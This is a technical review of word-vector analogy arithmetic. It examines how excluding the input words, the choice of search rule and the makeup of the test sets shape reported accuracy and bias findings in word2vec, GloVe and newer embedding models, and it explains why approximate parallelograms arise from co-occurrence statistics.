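The first part measures how well the two difference vectors agree, and the second is the distance between *king* and *queen*. The right answer scores higher than the start word only if the agreement exceeds the distance. With the numbers above, the agreement is 0.25 and the distance is 0.35, so *queen* scores 0.10 lower than *king*. Fournier and colleagues derived essentially this condition and found that the agreement is usually smaller than the distance in word2vec.

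We can turn this into an angle. For vectors of length 1, the squared length of d − c is 2(1 − cos(c, d)), or twice the distance. If b − a has the same length as d − c, the condition becomes

cos(b − a, d − c) > 1/2

so the two differences have to lie within 60 degrees of each other. In a perfect parallelogram the angle is zero and the query would succeed without help. But even for inflectional relations, the most nearly parallel type in word2vec, the typical angle is about 73 degrees. That is enough to nudge the ranking towards the right answer but usually not enough to displace the start word.

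Fournier and colleagues found that the differences b − a are about as long as the word vectors themselves, so they reject the competing explanation that b − a is too short to move the sum far from its starting word. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) suggest that explanation in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, as does Schluter (2018) in *The word analogy testing caveat*, who argues that a and b are often so close that they cancel. Even similar words can have a long difference vector. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 differ by a vector of length 1, and a cosine of 0.9 still leaves a difference of length 0.45. In the invented example, the sum y is about 38 degrees away from *king*, but no other word is closer to it.

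### Accuracy with and without exclusion

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the query on the Google test set without excluding the input words. Mikolov and colleagues published this set of 19,544 questions about 14 relations with word2vec. The answer was the start word c in 93% of cases and b in 5%. It was never a, which is what we would expect from the −1 in the last row of the table.

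Later papers measured how much accuracy depends on the rule. The table includes results on two other test sets. MSR has 8,000 grammar questions from the original 2013 paper on the method. BATS, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, has the forty relations that Fournier and colleagues used to measure how parallel word differences are.

| Source | Vectors | Questions | Accuracy with exclusion | Accuracy without |
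|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schluter | GloVe | Google | 71.9% | 19.4% |
| Schluter | GloVe | MSR | 61.6% | 11.9% |
| Rogers and colleagues | GloVe | BATS, all | 26.1% | 6.0% |
| Fournier and colleagues | word2vec | BATS, inflectional | 68.6% | 9.9% |
| Fournier and colleagues | word2vec | BATS, derivational | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Fournier and colleagues | word2vec | BATS, encyclopedic | 19.8% | 20.3% |
| Fournier and colleagues | word2vec | BATS, lexicographic | 6.3% | 0.6% |

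These drops are large, but the right answer tends to rank just below first place. When Rogers and colleagues left the input words among the candidates and accepted any of the top three answers, accuracy on inflectional questions rose from 10.5% to 72.2%.

The encyclopedic row is the exception, probably because excluding the input words makes some of its questions impossible. In "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", the answer is "white", which is an input word. The same problem appears when Rogers and colleagues sort GloVe's results by the cosine between b and d. Accuracy is 60% for cosines between 0.7 and 0.8, but 10% above 0.9, where b and d are often the same word.

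Schluter also tested the first step of the query, dividing each vector by its length. Without it, the three comparisons carry unequal weights:

|king| cos(x, king) − |man| cos(x, man) + |woman| cos(x, woman)

Without normalisation, an input word with a longer vector has more influence on the answer. For GloVe vectors with 300 coordinates, which have an average length of about 5, skipping normalisation lowered accuracy on the Google set from 71.9% to 65.3%. Allowing the input words as answers lowered it far more. With 50 coordinates, skipping normalisation had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by 26 points, compared with 16 for allowing the input words. Schluter regards normalisation as a distortion that makes the vectors look better than they are, since it discards whatever the training stored in their lengths. At the least, accuracies from two papers aren't comparable unless both used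 normalised vectors.

### Leaving out the difference, or reversing it

Even when the input words are excluded, the difference vector may contribute little to a correct answer. If *bananas* is the word closest to *banana*, excluding *banana* will produce the right plural almost regardless of what we add. Linzen tested this with three controls, all of which kept input exclusion. The first left out a and b and returned the nearest neighbour of c. The second left out only a and returned the word closest to b + c. The third reversed the difference vector, giving king + man − woman in the royal example.

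For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and moving in the opposite direction still gave the right answer 45% of the time. The full query improved on the nearest neighbour by only about ten percentage points, according to Rogers and colleagues. So a high score on plurals is mostly evidence that singular and plural nouns lie close together. This problem is less severe for other relations. The controls did poorly on superlatives, for example, and the full query always beat them.

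Linzen repeated the comparison with three sets of word2vec vectors that differed mainly in their context window, the number of words on each side of a word that count as its neighbours during training.

| Context window | Full query | Ignoring a | Nearest neighbour of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 words | 53% | 12% | 11% |
| 5 words | 60% | 31% | 24% |
| 10 words | 58% | 32% | 25% |

The vectors with the two-word window offer the best evidence for consistent differences because they have the largest gain over the controls, even though they have the lowest score on the standard test.

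Another check is to reverse the questions. If a consistent vector leads from city to country, subtracting it should lead from country to city, so accuracy should be about equal in both directions. Linzen found that accuracy fell by 11 points on average when the questions were reversed. It fell from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals, and from 69% to 17% for American cities and their states. Part of the second fall is unavoidable, because a state has many cities and only one counts as correct. But nearest neighbours are also asymmetric, since *Greece* can be the closest word to *Athens* without *Athens* being the closest word to *Greece*. Across relations, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour control, which suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from which words lie near each other.

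Rogers and colleagues approached the question from the other side. They grouped the BATS questions by the cosine between the start word and the right answer:

| cos(c, d) | Accuracy, GloVe | Accuracy, word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5% | 83.5% |

The three-cosine formula predicts this trend because cos(c, d) is one of its terms. But I doubt the trend settles how much the difference contributes, because close pairs may also be regular ones. Plurals and verb endings are both close and regular, and Fournier and colleagues found that relations with closer pairs also had higher pairing consistency, which measures whether the differences depend on matching the words correctly. Closeness can also be desirable, since we would want the vectors for *king* and *queen* to be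 close if the words differed only in gender.

Rogers and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the start word, *marry*, and the right answer, *remarry*, stayed the same, so the closeness between them was fixed. They varied only the example pair, using ten verbs and their *re-* forms. For instance, they asked for the word that stands to *marry* as *reacquire* stands to *acquire*. Only *apply–reapply* produced *remarry*. *Acquire–reacquire* gave *fiancée*, *tell–retell* gave *betrothed* and *appear–reappear* gave *marries*. *Remarry* often scored only a few hundredths lower than the word chosen. The result therefore depends on the choice of example pair, even for a relation as simple as adding *re-*.

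### Four other search rules

An obvious response to the dominance of closeness is to ignore it. Levy and Goldberg call this rule PairDirection. It returns the word x that maximises

cos(x − king, woman − man)

PairDirection compares the direction of the step from *king* to each candidate with that of the step from *man* to *woman*, ignoring length. On the Google set, its accuracy was 14.5%, against 62.7% for the ordinary query. Levy and Goldberg explain that in a whole vocabulary many words lie in roughly the right direction from *king*, so the rule tends to return something feminine that need not be royal. PairDirection did better than the ordinary query, 44.8% against 38.5%, on a task that asks for a ranking of given word pairs by how well they fit a relation, such as *wife–ring* against the example *king–crown*. The candidates in that task are already related words, so direction is most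 of what remains to judge. Mikolov and colleagues told Levy and Goldberg that they had used PairDirection for this task in their original paper without mentioning it.

3CosMul, which Levy and Goldberg proposed, corrects a different fault. In a sum, one large cosine can drown out the other two. They give the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", for which the ordinary query returns *Mosul*, an Iraqi city, instead of *Iraq*. These are the cosines in their count-based vectors:

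| Candidate | England | London | Baghdad | Sum rule | 3CosMul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mosul* | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| *Iraq* | 0.049 | 0.038 | 0.206 | 0.217 | 0.259 |

*Iraq* is half as similar again to *England* as *Mosul* is, because both are countries, but in absolute terms that is a gain of only 0.018. Similarity to *Baghdad* decides the sum. 3CosMul multiplies instead:

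cos(x, England) × cos(x, Baghdad) / (cos(x, London) + 0.001)

With the new rule, proportions matter, so *Iraq* scores highest. The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Embeddings can have negative cosines, so Levy and Goldberg first rescale each of their cosines to lie between 0 and 1. On the Google set, the new rule raised accuracy from 62.7% to 66.7% for word2vec and from 45.1% to 68.2% for the count-based vectors.

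Multiplication also makes the query less dependent on exclusion. With the invented cosines from the royal example, *queen* scores 0.93 and *king* 0.92, so *queen* narrowly ranks first even with the input words left in. Rogers and colleagues found a partial improvement on BATS. Without exclusion, 3CosMul's accuracy fell from 26.7% to 15.0%, while the ordinary query's fell to 6.0%.

The other two rules come from Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, and both replace the single example pair with many. 3CosAvg adds the average difference over a set of pairs to the start word:

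y = king + average of (bᵢ − aᵢ)

This is the same averaging used to build a concept direction, except that the result is not divided by its length. In both cases, averaging reduces the noise from individual pairs.

LRCos drops the difference vector altogether. It trains a logistic regression classifier to recognise words of the target type, with *woman*, *sister* and *wife* as positive examples and their male counterparts plus some random words as negative ones. It then returns the word x that maximises

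P(x belongs to the target type) × cos(x, king)

It finds the word closest to *king* among those classified as female. *King* itself should get a low probability, so a rule excluding it is hardly necessary. Rogers and colleagues measured 44.3% accuracy on BATS with the rule and 44.7% without it.

Drozd and colleagues compared these methods on BATS. The figures for word2vec's skip-gram vectors are typical:

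| Search rule | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PairDirection | 14.9% | 0.8% | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary query | 61.0% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 9.1% |
| 3CosAvg | 69.8% | 15.2% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| LRCos | 87.2% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 15.4% |

LRCos does best where the answers form a recognisable class, such as words ending in *-ness*. It may gain so little in the last column because synonyms don't form such a class. When the ordinary query fails, it often returns a neighbour of an input word that matches the wrong sense of that word. For "crow is to murder as fish is to what?", it returned *killing* instead of *school*. When LRCos fails, it more often returns a wrong word that has the right feature, such as *realizes* for "ask is to asks as happen is to what?"

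The comparison isn't quite fair because the ordinary query uses one example pair, while 3CosAvg and LRCos use nearly fifty. This difference matters less for finding out what the vectors contain than for ranking search rules.

### What exclusion and failure are evidence for

Excluding the input words is fair if the claim is that a program can complete analogies. Nobody who heard "man is to woman as king is to what?" would answer *king*, and Linzen concedes that a person would rule out the input words too. But Linzen objects that a rule built into the search can't also count as evidence about the geometry of the vectors. The rule removes *king*, the main counterexample to the claim that king − man + woman lands on *queen*, before the search is over.

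A failed query also doesn't prove that the vectors lack the relation, and Drozd and colleagues have good evidence of this. On the Google set, averaged over relations, the ordinary query scored 67.8% with GloVe and 49.4% with vectors computed by factorising a table of word counts. LRCos scored 70.9% with GloVe and 72.6% with the count-based vectors, so the count-based vectors contained information that the ordinary query had failed to recover.

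That isn't evidence for the parallelogram, because LRCos never uses the pairing. It can get from *France* to *Paris* by knowing which words are capitals and which of them is closest to *France*, without any consistent step from country to capital. The pairing consistency scores do measure whether that step is consistent. For inflectional relations in word2vec, they are well above chance, even though the ordinary query usually fails when the input words aren't excluded. The differences between correctly matched words point in similar directions, but not similar enough for the right answer to rank above the start word. Fournier and colleagues therefore recommend giving up the analogy query as a test of vectors and measuring the consistency of the differences directly.

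## Chosen examples and whole test sets

One successful query is weak evidence of how often queries succeed, so critics of the famous analogies complain of cherry-picking. The term covers several faults. A writer can print the queries that worked and omit the others. A writer can also report an answer without the rule that produced it, which misleads even if no queries are omitted. And a researcher can test mainly on relations that suit the method, so that even an accurate score makes the method look better than it is.

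### Showing only the successes

The paper that introduced word2vec mostly avoids showing only successful examples. Mikolov and colleagues printed thirty example answers, including mistakes such as *copper* is to *Cu* as *uranium* is to *plutonium*, and *Japan* is to *sushi* as *France* is to *tapas*. They added that the thirty would score only about 60% if an answer had to match exactly. People selected the successes later, when they retold the results. Huber complains that people have reduced word2vec to the *king* and *queen* example, although this is one person's impression.

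Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) describe a clearer case in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*. They checked a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias by Thomas Manzini and colleagues. Some of its examples had featured in the opening speech of a major computational linguistics conference. The first version of the paper reported that *black* is to *criminal* as *caucasian* is to *police*. But Manzini and colleagues had accidentally swapped the two groups in the query, so they had actually found *caucasian* paired with *criminal* and *black* with *police*. They could still find an answer that seemed to confirm the stereotype because they picked it by hand from the top answers.

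Two later versions corrected the query and changed the examples. Nissim and colleagues checked the last version's six answers with three search rules, and four were outside the top ten under every rule. One of those four was *warzone*, given as the answer to "Christian is to familial as Muslim is to what?" Its average rank under the ordinary query was 7,172.

### Leaving out the rule

Even a program's top-ranked answer can mislead readers who don't know which words it could return. In an earlier version of the article, also called *Fair is Better than Sensational*, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) re-ran analogies from three well-known papers, this time allowing the input words as answers. They used the same vectors as each paper and recorded the rank of the published answer. The table gives some of their results.

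| Query | Published answer | Its rank | Word in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man is to king as woman is to ... | *queen* | 2 | *king* |
| Paris is to France as Tokyo is to ... | *Japan* | 1 | *Japan* |
| Big is to bigger as cold is to ... | *colder* | 2 | *cold* |
| Einstein is to scientist as Picasso is to ... | *painter* | 1 | *painter* |
| Man is to computer programmer as woman is to ... | *homemaker* | 2 | *computer programmer* |
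| He is to doctor as she is to ... | *nurse* | 2 | *doctor* |
| Man is to doctor as woman is to ... | *nurse* | 3 | *doctor* |
| She is to sewing as he is to ... | *carpentry* | 4 | *sewing* |
| She is to lovely as he is to ... | *brilliant* | 10 | *lovely* |
| Christian is to conservative as Muslim is to ... | *regressive* | 53 | *moderate* |

Excluding the input words from the search is enough to explain a reported answer that actually ranks second, behind an input word. Answers that rank third or lower need another explanation. *Carpentry* and *brilliant* came from a different search rule, and *regressive* came from the paper whose examples Manzini and colleagues picked by hand.

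The best-known bias example is "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse". Given *man*, *doctor* and *woman*, the ordinary query returns *doctor* if the input words are allowed as answers and *gynecologist* if they are excluded. *Nurse* comes first only if the query uses *he* and *she* instead of *man* and *woman*, and the input words are excluded.

In the original papers, Mikolov and colleagues stated the rule, and Bolukbasi and colleagues discussed it in an appendix. But the standard software applies it by default, and Huber reports that many courses and tutorials never mention it. The rule is no longer obscure among researchers, and Liu and colleagues include it in their background section as an established weakness of the method.

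### Where *homemaker* came from

Bolukbasi and colleagues named their paper after the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker". According to Nissim and colleagues, this analogy came from the ordinary query, for which someone has to supply an occupation. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't say how many occupations they tried. Readers could easily assume that the analogy came from the generator they also built, which produces whole lists of analogies.

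The result depends a good deal on the word used for the occupation. *Homemaker* ranks second for *computer programmer*, but Nissim and colleagues found it at rank 165 for *programmer* and outside the top 10,000 for *coder*, *developer* and *hacker*. (*Developer* has other senses, such as a housebuilder, which may explain part of that result.) If the vectors strongly linked men with programming and women with housework, we would expect *homemaker* to rank high for these synonyms too.

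The generator leaves less to the researcher. It takes only *she* and *he* and looks for pairs of words x and y such that she is to x as he is to y, using the score

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is highest for pairs whose difference is parallel to she − he. The distance limit keeps the two words related, since vectors of length 1 that meet it are at most 60 degrees apart. Without the limit, *her* would be the best partner for most words because it is so feminine. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried choosing pairs whose difference was nearest to she − he, but that produced pairs such as *tripled–doubled*, which have little to do with gender.

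Bolukbasi and colleagues ran the generator on 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases, kept the best 150 pairs with no first word repeated, and showed each pair to ten crowdworkers. For 72 pairs, at least half of the crowdworkers accepted the analogy as appropriate, and for 29, a majority called it a stereotype. All ten accepted *queen–king*, while nine called *sewing–carpentry* a stereotype. Nobody accepted *lovely–brilliant* as appropriate, and only four called it a stereotype. The researchers printed all 150 pairs with their votes, including failures such as *kinda–guy*, so in this case they didn't show only the successes.

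The method still restricts what the list can contain. The pair *doctor–doctor* has a difference of zero, so it scores zero, and the generator can't return it even if *doctor* goes equally well with *she* and *he*. The generator also can't return words outside its vocabulary. Bolukbasi and colleagues started from the 50,000 most frequent entries in the vectors, and *computer programmer* ranks 57,255th, so the generator couldn't have produced the analogy in their paper's title.

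Nissim and colleagues varied both settings for "man is to doctor as woman is to ...", using the generator's score to find the last word:

| Limit on distance | Top 10,000 words | Top 50,000 words | Top 100,000 words | Top 500,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | *doctors* | *doctors* | *gynecologist* | *gynecologist* |
| 0.9 | *nurse* | *nurse* | *gynecologist* | *gynecologist* |
| 1.0 | *nurse* | *midwife* | *gynecologist* | *gynecologist* |
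| 1.1 | *nurse* | *midwife* | *gynecologist* | *nurse midwife* |
| 1.2 | *woman* | *woman* | *gynecologist* | *nurse midwife* |

A researcher could pick settings from this table to support almost any claim about bias, and there is no list of correct answers to tune them against.

The limit is a maximum distance, so it removes words that are too far from the start word. The 2019 version of Nissim and colleagues' paper mistakenly criticised it for removing words that are too close, such as *magnificent* for *lovely*. *Brilliant* ranks above *magnificent* because the score depends only on the direction of the step from *lovely*, whereas the ordinary query also gives closer words higher scores. The 2020 version describes the limit correctly.

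### A poor measure of a real bias

Nissim and colleagues conclude that analogies do not measure bias accurately. If *doctor* is the unbiased answer and the program is not allowed to return it, then returning *nurse* is not evidence of bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues' remedy was to remove the gender component from words that should be neutral. Afterwards, "he is to doctor as she is to ..." gave *physician* instead of *nurse*, but the program still could not return *doctor*.

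But the unrestricted answer, *doctor*, is not evidence of fairness either. The search returns the start word so often that getting it back gives almost no information about bias. The same search returns *king* for the royal query and *cold* for "big is to bigger as cold is to ...", and nobody concludes from those results that the vectors lack information about gender or comparatives.

Nissim and colleagues say that word vectors contain human biases, but suspect that analogies have exaggerated some and perhaps hidden others. Their longer lists of answers are more informative than any single answer. For doctor − man + woman, the words after *doctor* include *gynecologist*, *nurse*, *pediatrician*, *obstetrician* and *midwife*. For doctor − woman + man, they include *physician*, *surgeon*, *cardiologist* and *neurosurgeon*. Some of this difference reflects the sex of the patients rather than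 the doctors, since gynecologists and obstetricians treat women, but that can't explain *nurse* or *surgeon*.

Other evidence doesn't depend on analogies. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured where occupations fall along the direction from *he* to *she*, and asked crowdworkers how stereotypically male or female each occupation was. The two rankings correlated at 0.51. This comparison involves no search, so no rule about input words can affect the result.

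The size of the bias is harder to judge. For 327 occupations, the average absolute cosine with the gender direction was 0.08, which Bolukbasi and colleagues describe as substantial for many of the words. Random directions in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05, so the excess is modest. The correlation with human ratings is more convincing, because random overlaps wouldn't correlate with stereotypes.

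### What the Google test set contains

Running a whole test set keeps researchers from picking single examples, but someone still has to choose which relations to test. Mikolov and colleagues divided the 19,544 questions of the Google set into 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic ones. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, point out that 56.72% of the semantic questions are about countries and their capitals, which is about 5,030 questions, or a quarter of the whole set. Another 2,500 or so ask which state an American city belongs to, so about 85% of the semantic questions are about geography. Currencies and family words, such as *brother–sister*, make up the remaining 1,300 or so. Most of the syntactic relations are inflections, such as plurals, past tenses and comparatives.

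The number of questions also overstates the amount of evidence. Mikolov and colleagues wrote a short list of word pairs for each relation and combined the pairs into questions. The 2,500 questions about American cities come from only 68 pairs, so each pair appears in about 70 questions, and one city with a badly placed vector can cause dozens of wrong answers. The effective sample size is closer to the number of pairs.

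An average over such a set depends heavily on its mixture of relations. In the 2019 version of their article, Nissim and colleagues gave the accuracy of the Google News vectors for each relation separately:

| Relation | Example | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | *great–greater* | 90.8% | 24.7% |
| Nationality adjective | *Switzerland–Swiss* | 89.9% | 73.8% |
| Plural nouns | *mouse–mice* | 86.0% | 4.7% |
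| Family | *brother–sister* | 84.6% | 32.6% |
| Common capitals | *Athens–Greece* | 83.2% | 44.5% |
| City to state | *Chicago–Illinois* | 70.9% | 10.2% |
| Opposites with a prefix | *ethical–unethical* | 42.7% | 1.7% |
| Adjective to adverb | *rapid–rapidly* | 27.7% | 2.0% |
| Currency | *Angola–kwanza* | 27.4% | 18.1% |

When the input words are allowed as answers, accuracy holds up far better for nationality adjectives than for any other category. Plurals, which seem to be one of the method's best results when the input words are excluded, fall to almost zero. Adverbs and currencies score low even with the input words excluded, but a single average hides this.

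### A balanced test

Gladkova and colleagues built BATS to correct the imbalance. It has 99,200 questions covering forty relations, ten of each of the four types. For the grammatical relations, they left out words that belong to more than one part of speech, whereas the Google set includes pairs like *walk–walks*, which could be verbs or nouns. They also accepted several answers where more than one is right, so both *mammal* and *canine* count for *dog*.

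This should have made some questions easier. Yet GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the Google set scored 28.5% on BATS. The vectors and the search rule were the same, so the fall comes entirely from the questions. Gladkova and colleagues also tested vectors computed by factorising a table of word counts, which averaged 22.1% at their best. Here are some of the relations behind that average:

| Relation | Example | Accuracy |
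|---|---|---|
| Capital to country | *Athens–Greece* | 77% |
| Regular plural | *student–students* | 71% |
| Superlative | *strong–strongest* | 57% |
| Binary opposite | *up–down* | 33% |
| Male to female | *actor–actress* | 25% |
| Verb with *re-* | *create–recreate* | 24% |
| Exact synonym | *sofa–couch* | 16% |
| Animal to sound | *dog–bark* | 3% |
| Verb to agent | *provide–provider* | 2% |
| Noun with *-less* | *life–lifeless* | 0% |
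| Member to group | *player–team* | 0% |
| Animal to shelter | *fox–den* | 0% |

GloVe did better on most relations, but the pattern of easy and hard ones was the same. Many of the wrong answers to semantic questions were grammatical forms of an input word. For the colour that goes with *potato* as *red* goes with *cherry*, the program returned *potatoes*. Gladkova and colleagues suggest excluding such forms along with the input words, which would raise the scores but give readers another rule to know about.

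Low accuracy on BATS shows that the arithmetic isn't general. The vectors may still contain information relating foxes to dens, which a different search rule might find.

### Gains over a plain search

High accuracy has the opposite problem, since a query can succeed just because the right answer was nearby. *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality* (Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov, 2017) addressed this using word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia and 152,251 questions pooled from BATS, the Google set and two other sets. The questions covered 147 relations, many of them overlapping.

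For each question they recorded one divided by the rank of the right answer, which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and 0.1 for tenth. They then scored two plain searches the same way, one for words similar to b and one for words similar to c, the two words that the query adds, and kept the better score as a baseline. The gain is the query's score minus this baseline. For "dog is to dogs as horse is to horses" the gain is zero, because *horses* is already the nearest word to *horse*. The baseline is demanding because it uses the right answer to choose between the two searches.

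| Type of relation | Number of relations | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Named entities, such as countries and capitals | 10 | 0.420 |
| Inflection | 30 | 0.345 |
| Derivation | 12 | 0.106 |
| Other relations of meaning | 95 | 0.000 |

For the 95 relations in the last row, the arithmetic was on average no better than looking up a neighbour. Most of these relations come from a single collection of word pairs, and Finley and colleagues acknowledge that the data may be too noisy for a fair test. But the arithmetic clearly failed on some relations. For binary opposites such as *up* and *down*, it lowered the score from 0.436 with the plain search to less than 0.38 with the full query.

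Relations between male and female words were the only group in that row with a clearly positive result. Finley and colleagues observe that the *king* and *queen* example comes from this group, and ask whether the accepted view reflects "a selective focus on easier tasks". Such a focus is a different fault from dropping bad results. Someone could run every gender query, publish all the answers and explain the exclusion rule, and still give a false idea of how the method handles synonyms or the parts of a car.

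Even within gender, the choice of pairs matters:

| Relation and test set | Plain search | Full query | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common capitals, Google | 0.200 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| Superlatives, Google | 0.113 | 0.713 | 0.600 |
| Male–female, Google | 0.618 | 0.933 | 0.316 |
| Male–female, BATS | 0.317 | 0.557 | 0.240 |
| Plural nouns, Google | 0.711 | 0.841 | 0.130 |

The two male–female rows use the same vectors and nominally the same relation, but BATS has a wider range of words, and its baseline and gain are both lower. Capitals have the largest gain of all, so their heavy weight in the Google set makes the method look better than it is. Plurals don't have this effect because their baseline is already high.

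### Newer embedding models

Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) re-ran BATS in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, comparing thirteen models on a list of about 80,000 words. For the language models, they entered each word on its own and took the last hidden state, averaging over tokens if the model split the word. They excluded the input words throughout. The table shows results for the ordinary query and for LRCos, which replaces the difference vector with a trained classifier.

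| Model | Ordinary query | LRCos |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ada-002 | 41.2% | 37.5% |
| Google's PaLM 2 Gecko | 39.8% | 53.4% |
| GloVe | 34.8% | 48.8% |
| word2vec | 32.3% | 46.1% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 14.5% | 13.1% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| OpenELM 3B | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The abstract's claim that large language models perform better on analogies is true of ada-002 and Gecko, which their makers offer specifically as embedding models. The five openly available language models in the comparison all did worse than GloVe and word2vec, whose vectors are a decade older. The older methods had a small advantage because they covered only 50,000 to 60,000 of the words, which left fewer possible wrong answers, but that could hardly explain a gap between 35% and 5%.

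Even the best model in the comparison missed more than half of the questions with the ordinary query, which shows that newer vectors haven't made the arithmetic reliable. None of these models is still current, and Mahajan and colleagues give no results with the input words allowed.

### Reporting an analogy result

A report of a single query should name the vectors, the vocabulary and the search rule, and state whether the program could return the input words. Nissim and colleagues ask for the whole list down to the reported word, so a writer who mentions the tenth answer should also give the first nine. The report should also include results for the reversed query and a few synonyms, and the number of queries tried. An honest report of the doctor example would be that in the Google News vectors, with the input words allowed, the closest words to doctor − man + woman are *doctor*, *gynecologist*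 and *nurse*, in that order, while the closest to doctor − woman + man are *doctor*, *physician* and *doctors*.

For a test set, the equivalent is to report each relation's score separately, along with the number of word pairs tested and the score from a plain neighbour search. The report would also show how much the score depends on excluding the input words, so "86% on plural nouns" would become "86% with the input words excluded and 5% with them allowed".

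## Why static embeddings form approximate parallelograms

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words appear near each other, yet the vector from *man* to *woman* points in roughly the same direction as the vector from *king* to *queen*. An explanation therefore has to start from the training text, and it has to allow for the directions matching only approximately.

### How ratios become differences

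The relevant statistic compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

Here p(c | w) is the probability of finding the word c near the word w. If *throne* is eight times as common near *king* as in text generally, the PMI of the two words is log 8, or about 2.1.

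Word2vec learns two vectors for every word, one for its appearances as the central word and one for its appearances as a neighbour, or context word. The second set usually gets thrown away after training. Levy and Goldberg proved in another 2014 paper that, given enough coordinates, skip-gram training does best when

w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

where w is a word vector, c is a context vector and k is the number of false neighbours per real one. GloVe fits the logarithm of the raw count instead, with a learned constant for each word, which comes to much the same thing.

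Now suppose that changing a word from male to female multiplies the probability of each neighbour by a fixed amount, for royals and commoners alike. These probabilities are invented:

| Neighbour | Near *king* | Near *queen* | Near *man* | Near *woman* | Ratio, female to male | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *she* | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 4 | 1.39 |
| *he* | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 1/4 | −1.39 |
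| *dress* | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 | 0.0012 | 3 | 1.10 |
| *throne* | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities don't change by a constant amount. *She* gains 0.006 between *king* and *queen* but 0.009 between *man* and *woman*. Only the ratios match, and taking logarithms turns them into differences:

(queen − king) · c = PMI(queen, c) − PMI(king, c) = log [p(c | queen) / p(c | king)]

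The terms log k and p(c) cancel. The same calculation for woman − man gives the same number, so the two difference vectors have equal dot products with every context vector. If the context vectors span the whole space, the two difference vectors must be identical, so queen − king = woman − man.

This derivation requires the ratios to match for every context word, but some don't. For example, *bee* is more common near *queen* than near *king*, and there is no comparable difference between *woman* and *man*. The derivation also requires the dot products to equal the PMI values exactly, which isn't possible with a few hundred coordinates per word and a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The published explanations differ mainly in which of these problems they address.

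### The ratio argument behind GloVe

Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, reached the same logarithms from the other end, by asking what word vectors ought to encode. Their example compares *ice* with *steam* in six billion tokens of text:

| | *solid* | *gas* | *water* | *fashion* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability near *ice* | 0.00019 | 0.000066 | 0.0030 | 0.000017 |
| Probability near *steam* | 0.000022 | 0.00078 | 0.0022 | 0.000018 |
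| Ratio | 8.9 | 0.085 | 1.36 | 0.96 |

*Water* is the most common of these neighbours for both words, but its ratio is close to 1 because it hardly distinguishes them. The ratios for *solid* and *gas*, which do distinguish them, are far from 1. Pennington and colleagues concluded that vector learning should start from these ratios.

They then required that some function F recover each ratio from the difference between the two word vectors:

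F((ice − steam) · c) = p(c | ice) / p(c | steam)

F has to turn a difference into a ratio, which the exponential function does, so w · c should equal log p(c | w). GloVe's training fits this equation, with the added constants.

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) objects that GloVe's derivation assumes the linear relationship instead of explaining it. The objection is fair, because Pennington and colleagues required the model to use vector differences. But word2vec has no such requirement and shows the same regularities, and it also fits logarithms. A comparison in the GloVe paper suggests that the logarithm matters a great deal. On the Google analogy set, vectors from a plain factorisation of the counts scored 7.3%, while vectors from a factorisation of log(1 + count) scored 60.1%. GloVe itself scored 71.7% with the same amount of text and the same number of coordinates (300).

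### Why compression doesn't destroy the pattern

Arora and colleagues were more worried about the fitting error. When they fitted dot products to PMI values from Wikipedia, the average error was 17%. An analogy query combines six dot products, and the best answer typically beats the second best by less than the error, so one would expect the noise to hide the pattern.

Their explanation begins with an imaginary process that generates text. A "discourse vector" c, which represents the current topic, drifts slowly through the space. At each step, the process produces a word w with probability proportional to exp(c · w), so words whose vectors line up with the topic are more likely. If the word vectors are also spread evenly in all directions, the PMI of two words is approximately their dot product divided by the number of coordinates. This holds even when there are few coordinates, a case that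 Levy and Goldberg's proof does not cover.

The even spread also reduces the effect of noise. Each word in the vocabulary gives one equation for the unknown vector queen − king, in which the dot product of that vector with the word's own vector is proportional to a log-ratio plus an error. Arora and colleagues had 68,430 words, and so that many equations for a few hundred unknown coordinates. Solving them together averages out most of the error. For n words and d coordinates, the relative error is multiplied by about √(d/n), which for 300 coordinates would be roughly one fifteenth. This would explain why vectors with fewer coordinates often do better on analogies.

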